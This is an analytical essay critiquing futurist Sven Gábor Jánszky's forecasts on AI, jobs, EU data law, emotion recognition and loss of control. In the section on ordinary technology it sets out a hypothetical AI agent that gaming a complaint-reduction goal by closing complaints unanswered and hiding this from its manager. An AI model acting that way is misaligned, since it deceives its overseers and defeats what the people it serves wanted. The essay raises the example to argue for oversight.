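His calculation also treats workers as interchangeable. 5 Sterne Redner's *New trend analysis from 2b AHEAD* reports his argument that many industries will run out of skilled workers unless they automate. He also calls for social innovations in nursing, skilled trades and rural services. But by his own timeline, AI affects language-based work first. Software that writes reports can't lift patients or repair heating systems, so Germany could have too few nurses and too many office workers at the same time. Humanoid robots might eventually fill the shortage, but a slide that dates them to 2026 is weak evidence that they will do so in time.

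Early evidence fits his view that language-based work is affected first. *KI und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a briefing for the Austrian parliament by technology assessment researchers at ÖAW-ITA, finds the risks mainly in service work, including skilled service work. One risk is deskilling, the loss of abilities that workers no longer practise. The briefing also warns that the methods behind job forecasts are uncertain, which is especially relevant to forecasts that name a year.

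Young people may feel the change first. In *Der überflüssige Mensch*, a set of lecture slides, Köszegi cites a Stanford analysis of American payroll data by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. It found that in occupations exposed to AI, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 percent relative to other groups. This fits poorly with Jánszky's calculation, which treats new workers as scarce and so implies that employers should compete for them. But the figure is American, and a relative fall doesn't necessarily mean that fewer young people were in work.

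Jánszky looks forward to 2035. He expects machines to take over the tasks that people now do to earn a living. He thinks this will give people more time for relationships, personal development and perhaps spiritual questions, and allow them "to become more human again". He says society will have to choose between shorter hours and millions of unemployed, and suggests working four hours a day or two days a week. He has plenty of projects and doesn't expect to be bored. He links other people's gloomier reactions to their distrust of their fellow humans.

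Lost income is a bigger problem than boredom. Someone who goes from working five days a week to two needs two and a half times the hourly pay to keep the same income. Companies could afford that if AI made each remaining hour of work much more productive, but if AI mostly does the work without people, the gains go first to whoever owns the AI. Jánszky, with his companies and investment funds, is better placed to share in those gains than most employees, and he doesn't say in the interview how the rest would be paid.

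### Static, real-time and forecast data

Jánszky now considers data protection more important than he did in 2018. He told d.velop that people need to distinguish three kinds of data. Static data, such as a name, address or phone number, don't change. Real-time data show what someone is doing, thinking or feeling now. His example is the interview, which didn't exist ten minutes earlier and would be irrelevant ten minutes later. Forecast data are predictions AI derives from other data, and he considers them the most interesting for future business.

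Jánszky thinks static data are almost worthless to anyone who wants to sell him something or manipulate him, because knowing how to spell his name doesn't help them. This underrates static data. A company can infer something about income from an address, and it can use a phone number to connect a conversation today with a purchase last year. Real-time data are much less useful about an unknown person than about a customer with a history.

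His main example is the call centre, where software analyses a caller's voice and detects their emotional state "quite accurately". The centre then steers the conversation accordingly. With a psychological profile or an AI model, he says, the software can also infer things like the caller's level of education. The voice is real-time data, and the guess about education is forecast data.

He gives no figure for the accuracy. EU lawmakers were more sceptical. They expressed serious concern about the scientific basis of emotion recognition systems in the preamble to the EU AI Act, the 2024 law that bans some uses of AI and regulates others by level of risk. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person doesn't always express them in the same way. Inaccurate software can do harm, since a caller it wrongly labels as aggressive may get worse treatment.

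### What EU law covers

Jánszky says he sees no protection for real-time and forecast data in the GDPR or the AI Act. He says today's rules are based on an idea of data from around 2000.

This misdescribes what the GDPR covers. Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, however briefly that information matters. The regulation applies to automated processing even if nobody keeps the data in a database. Article 4 also defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates a person, in particular to analyse or predict things like health, preferences, reliability, behaviour or movements. That is close to his definition of forecast data. The EU's 1995 data protection directive already restricted decisions based solely on an automated evaluation of someone's creditworthiness or conduct.

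The GDPR also gives people rights over forecasts made about them. They can stop a company from profiling them for direct marketing, and they don't have to give a reason. Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right has exceptions for contracts that require such a decision, laws that authorise it and explicit consent. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about Schufa, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score, which is a forecast of whether someone will pay, can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

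The AI Act applies to his call centre. It defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which include characteristics of the voice. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In guidelines published that month, the European Commission said that a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, but that the ban doesn't cover tracking its customers' emotions.

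So the customer, the person Jánszky is worried about, gets the weaker protection. Since August 2026, the Act has required companies to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition. It also classes emotion recognition systems as high-risk, which brings stricter requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. These requirements were due to take effect on the same date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

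The Act's definition of emotion recognition also leaves gaps. The interviewer asked Jánszky about reports that DeepSeek, the Chinese chatbot, tracks how users type, and he agreed that this was an example of what he meant. Under the Act, inferring an emotion from someone's typing rhythm counts as emotion recognition because the rhythm is biometric, but inferring it from the words they typed does not. Guessing a caller's education isn't emotion recognition either, so the caller has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

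Jánszky's argument about timing is stronger. The GDPR normally gives a company a month to answer a request to see or erase data, and in his example the data stop mattering after ten minutes. The delete-all button he once proposed would also come too late. Real-time data call for rules that apply before the listening starts. The GDPR has some, since a company needs a legal basis for collecting the data and must tell people what it will use them for. But a caller who wants help with a broken router may well agree just to get past the recorded announcement.

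He could also have noted that Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If software tells a call-centre employee that a customer sounds desperate, and the employee then offers a smaller discount, a person has made the decision and the article probably doesn't apply. Jánszky forecasts that by 2035 every company decision will work this way, with AI preparing it and a human signing it off. The Schufa ruling narrows this loophole when the human merely follows the score. But a customer relying on the ruling would have to show how much weight the employee gave the software's advice, and the company holds most of the evidence.

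## How he answers fears of losing control

Jánszky thinks AI could run the basic processes of the economy around 2040. This raises the fear of losing control, meaning that people could no longer correct, stop or redirect the systems that affect them. He has answered fears about technology at some length twice, in the handout for a keynote he gave in about 2020 and in a 2025 interview with d.velop.

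Neither text mentions superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in almost every field), misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its makers or users didn't intend), human extinction or a pause in AI development. d.velop came close by asking whether AI would outpace humans. Jánszky replied with his timeline for who will make decisions, but didn't say whether people could take a decision back from an AI. His views on these subjects are hard to find elsewhere, though his books and hundreds of talks may include them. This doesn't show that he denies the risks. He does offer general reasons for optimism about technology, and it's fair to ask whether they should reassure someone who fears losing control of AI.

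### The record of progress

In the handout, Jánszky writes that a sober futurist doesn't believe in the apocalypse that newspapers print every day, because "our data" give no reason for such pessimism. He presents no data from his own firm, but recommends *Factfulness* (2018), which the Swedish physician Hans Rosling wrote with his son and daughter-in-law. *Factfulness* uses international statistics to show that extreme poverty and child deaths have fallen a lot, while most people believe the world is getting worse.

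Besides documenting progress, Rosling asked thousands of people in many countries multiple-choice questions about the state of the world. On average they did worse than random guessing, mostly because they were too gloomy. If people are consistently too gloomy about the present, that is a reason to trust their feelings about the future somewhat less.

That is a good reason to discount a general mood of fear, but an argument about a specific danger needs its own answer. Child deaths fell because doctors and governments fought known diseases for decades and learned from their failures. People who lost control of a very capable AI might not get a second attempt.

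The record also comes from a world without such AI. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a new technology is harmless or that it has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe in any decade. Centuries of progress before the technology existed shouldn't change those odds, since they fit both possibilities equally well. Even a first decade without a catastrophe would raise the probability that the technology is harmless only from 50 to about 53 percent, because such a decade was 90 percent likely even if the technology is dangerous.

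Rosling didn't conclude that catastrophes were unlikely. In the same book he named five global risks that worried him (a pandemic, a financial collapse, a world war, climate change and extreme poverty), and he warned readers not to assume that a line on a chart will stay straight. AI isn't among the five, as Jánszky could point out, but Rosling died in 2017, almost six years before ChatGPT was released.

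Jánszky is far more optimistic than the book he recommends, though his optimism is conditional. He writes that "if we do it right", by 2030 people could be living to at least 120, with the energy problem solved and global warming halted.

### Naturalism, technologism and a condition

Jánszky thinks the conflict between the last two ideologies left in the world will shape the decade. He calls one naturalism, whose followers want humanity to restore the world's balance by submitting to nature. Followers of the other, technologism, believe that only data, algorithms and technology can correct nature's unfairness in line with the human ideals of liberty, equality and fraternity.

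The quarrel over control of AI doesn't look like this, though some others do, such as those over genetically modified crops. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote an AI textbook that more than 1,500 universities use, according to *It's time to get rid of the CEO* (Bomke, 2026). He told Handelsblatt (2026) that if people create systems more powerful than themselves that they can't control, they will lose any say over their own existence, as chimpanzees have lost theirs to humans. He was explaining a letter about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people at any intellectual task. He said that the letter wasn't a call for a ban, and that AGI should come only when it is clear how to make it safe, in a way that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts.

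Russell's position isn't submission to nature. Jánszky might reply that Russell is a technologist with scruples, but then the important disagreement is among technologists, and Jánszky's two ideologies don't help decide which of them is right.

He concedes that a leap in intelligence doesn't automatically bring progress in humanity, and that new threats will arise that cause great problems for our idea of what a human being is. He doesn't list these threats, but his forecasts include the grandfather bot, 3D-printed hearts and small changes to people's genes, which raise hard questions about what is human. Even if people answered these questions to their own satisfaction, they might still be unable to correct the AI running their economy.

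Jánszky finds the decline of intuition bearable if something better replaces it and "if we humans shape and control this development". This is the closest he comes to a safety requirement. It would be demanding if he applied it strictly, because somebody would have to check that the replacement was better and be able to reverse the change if it wasn't.

The only controls Jánszky names are the on/off switch and the delete-all-data button, which were meant for one person's assistant and data. A runner can switch off the software that recommends her shoes. But if AI runs payments, food deliveries and the power supply, her switch won't affect them, and a government that switched off the whole system would also stop the deliveries. Control on that scale would need something between leaving the AI alone and stopping it, such as a way to correct one part while the rest keeps working, or people who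 can still do the job without it.

### Ordinary and unnoticed

By 2025 Jánszky was comparing AI with the pocket calculator, which people once feared and now hardly notice. Electricity would have been a better comparison, because it also frightened people at first and, unlike a calculator, runs in the background of the whole economy, as Jánszky expects AI to do. The AI researcher Björn Ommer compares AI with electricity in an interview with Lüber (2026), *Artificial intelligence is like electricity*, and also predicts that people will soon stop noticing the technology underneath.

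But electricity became safe because engineers added fuses and insulation and inspectors checked the wiring, not because people got used to it. Asbestos became ordinary too, but it was still dangerous, and for decades people didn't notice it in their walls.

His argument also conflicts with his own condition, since people can't easily shape and control something they hardly notice. He could answer that a few experts would monitor AI for everyone, as engineers do with the power grid. That's reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the experts can control AI.

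People give AI agents goals, which electric current doesn't have. A company might tell an agent to halve the number of open customer complaints. The agent could do this by solving the customers' problems, but also by closing complaints without answering them or by making the complaint form harder to find. The difference between what the company wanted, satisfied customers, and the goal it gave the agent is a small case of misalignment.

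A manager who spots the trick can stop it. A more capable agent might predict this and hide what it was doing, because the figure stays lower if the manager doesn't find out. It wouldn't need malice or consciousness to do this, only a goal and the ability to predict the manager, and Jánszky expects AI to be good at predicting people.

### Trust in people

Jánszky told d.velop that people react to his forecast for 2040 in two ways. Some welcome it because humans will have more time to be creative, and he says these people have an optimistic view of humanity. Others find it terrible because people might become bored and degenerate, and he says they distrust their fellow humans. He concludes that whether someone thinks the development of AI is good or bad depends heavily on their view of humanity.

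Jánszky is largely right about the fear he picked, because whether a two-day working week would lead to more choirs or more drinking does depend on what people are like. But misalignment is a fault in a machine, and someone who trusts people can still worry about it, just as a parent can trust the school bus driver and still want the brakes tested. Bomke describes Russell as a former technology optimist who now warns about AI. Russell's argument doesn't require a low opinion of people, since chimpanzees lost their say through no flaw in their characters.

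Attributing a fear to someone's temperament also doesn't show that the fear is mistaken, just as a critic wouldn't refute Jánszky's optimism by attributing it to his investments.

He could extend his argument by saying that people build these systems, so anyone who trusts people can trust the builders to notice trouble and stop. This argument depends on what the builders can notice.

If a developer tests a model and finds no sign that it would do serious harm, the model may have learned the aims its makers intended, or it may only lack the ability to do much damage. The test result could look the same in both cases.

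Jánszky could fairly cite such a result against anyone who says that this particular model is about to cause a catastrophe. It would help him much less with 2040, because he forecasts that AI will become much more capable. A model that is safe mainly because there is a lot it can't do becomes less safe as it learns to do more, even if its developers are honest and well-meaning.

### What the sceptics can offer him

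Jánszky could instead answer that extinction scenarios are too speculative to plan for, as some scholars argue in detail. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future, and found bold claims that were often unsubstantiated. Many authors assumed that AI would become conscious, without showing how. Almost none discussed what AI depends on, such as chips, money and politics. One exception was Thorstad, who argued that growth in AI's abilities would be limited by resources and the laws of physics.

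Bareis and colleagues also cite some strikingly confident predictions from the papers they reviewed. One author argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, while another paper speculates that progress in language-based agents could reduce the likelihood of a catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05 percent. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures seem objective and make the people who produce them look like experts on the future.

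Much of this criticism is deserved, but it doesn't show that the fear is unfounded. The complaints agent doesn't need to be conscious, so doubts about conscious machines don't weaken that argument. The review covers only papers that Bareis and colleagues found in two academic databases in September 2024, so it misses the next two years, when AI agents became much more capable. AI has taken on longer and longer tasks despite the bottlenecks, though they may still stop it from reaching superintelligence.

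Other sceptics question the people giving the warnings. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor in Vienna, said in Profil's *Sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025) that the public tends to credit computer scientists who work closely with large language models with extraordinary knowledge. An expert on the website of DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, notes that OpenAI's head Sam Altman is also a businessman, whose statements attract investment. The expert considers the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI improves itself too fast for people to follow, possible in the long term but not imminent.

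The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all warned of the end of humanity, according to *KI*, an article from the Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW). Jánszky can't comfortably dismiss these warnings as self-interested, because his firm's own forecasts rest on interviews with insiders, including technology chiefs with products to sell. The same objection would be a reason to doubt those forecasts. If he trusts insiders, he should also ask them about this danger and publish their answers.

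The sceptics aren't optimistic about AI either. The academy's article moves from the warnings to existing dangers, which three of its researchers discuss. Bareis and colleagues want more attention paid to problems such as the power of large technology companies and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups. They also criticise papers that treat the growth of AI's abilities as a given, as if society had no part in it, and this criticism applies to Jánszky's last answer. Their criticism of confident numbers also applies to the dates on his slides.

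### "None of us can change this development"

At the end of the interview with d.velop, Jánszky said that neither he nor his audience could change how AI develops. Large companies and forces "over which we have no control" drive it, he said, and people can only determine what they and those close to them make of it. He had already written in the handout that nobody can really influence the technological and social trends of the future and that futurists can only forecast them.

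This is sensible advice for an individual manager. A firm that refuses to use AI won't stop its competitors from using it, and a person who worries about 2040 still has to choose a career now. Jánszky also thinks the worst thing people could do is keep themselves and their children from dealing with a future that is coming anyway.

But this position conflicts with his condition that humans should shape and control the development. If the loss of intuition is bearable only when humans control the development, and nobody can influence it, then the loss isn't bearable by his own standard. He could answer that each person controls their own assistant, but that brings back the limits of the switch. He could also answer that the people who run the large companies control the development. Most people would then depend on executives they can't vote out, and he has said himself that those companies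 aim to make money.

He also concludes too quickly that nobody can do what one person can't. A parliament can change the speed limit even though no single driver can. Jánszky accepts this elsewhere in the same interview, when he says he expects society to choose between shorter working hours and mass unemployment.

Governments and companies were at least trying to influence the development in 2026. JETZT's *Vergiss deinen Arbeitsplatz, angeblich gefährdet KI die Menschheit* (2026) reports that a group of states including Austria called for independent experts to test new models before release and for governments to tell one another about serious incidents. The group also suggested an international body that could carry out inspections, set binding standards and call emergency meetings if AI passed certain levels of performance. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports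 that Anthropic, one of the companies driving the development, said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". These are only demands, and as that article's title suggests, such efforts often fail. Still, Anthropic's call for a way to slow the development makes it hard to call the development unchangeable.

Gerd Leonhard, another German futurist who gives keynotes to companies, draws the opposite conclusion from a similar starting point. In *Es ist für eine Regulierung der Superintelligenz nicht zu spät*, an interview with Müller (2025) in a sponsored supplement to the Swiss newspaper NZZ, he agrees that technology can solve practical problems such as shortages of energy and water. He also thinks rejecting AI would be economic suicide for a company. But he would allow AI only as a tool and put superintelligence under strict global rules, because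 nobody could undo it once it existed. In a keynote in Barcelona on 17 November 2026, summarized in Leonhard (2026), *Gerd Leonhard Keynote Metafuturo 2026*, he rejected "the idea that we have no choice" and said that people can decide which decisions to keep in human hands.

Jánszky and Leonhard also differ on timing. Jánszky expects AI to remain an assistant until about 2030, which makes the years before then look fairly safe. Leonhard told Müller that it wasn't too late to regulate superintelligence but that it might be by 2030 or even earlier, so for him those years may be the only ones in which rules could still work.

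Leonhard's specific proposal is weak. He suggests a legal limit on the performance of chips that could make superintelligence possible, and compares it with the rules that keep reactors producing certain kinds of plutonium out of civilian use. A company could get around a limit on each chip by linking more chips together, so the rule would have to cover the total computing power a developer uses. Even that rule would weaken as better software let developers do more with the same computing power.

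Jánszky has a better argument in genetics, where societies allow doctors to treat diseases but forbid them to breed a "superbaby". In the handout, however, he had used nearly the same example to predict the opposite, that by 2030 German women would fly to China on holiday and come home pregnant with a guaranteed healthy designer baby. That prediction is the strongest case for his fatalism, since a ban in one country may just move the business to another, and an AI company can move more easily than a clinic. But in December 2019 a Chinese court sent the scientist He Jiankui to prison for his part in creating the first gene-edited babies, so even the country where Jánszky expected people to get around the rules was enforcing limits. AI will be harder to restrain, because gene-edited babies offered governments no prospect of a military or economic lead.
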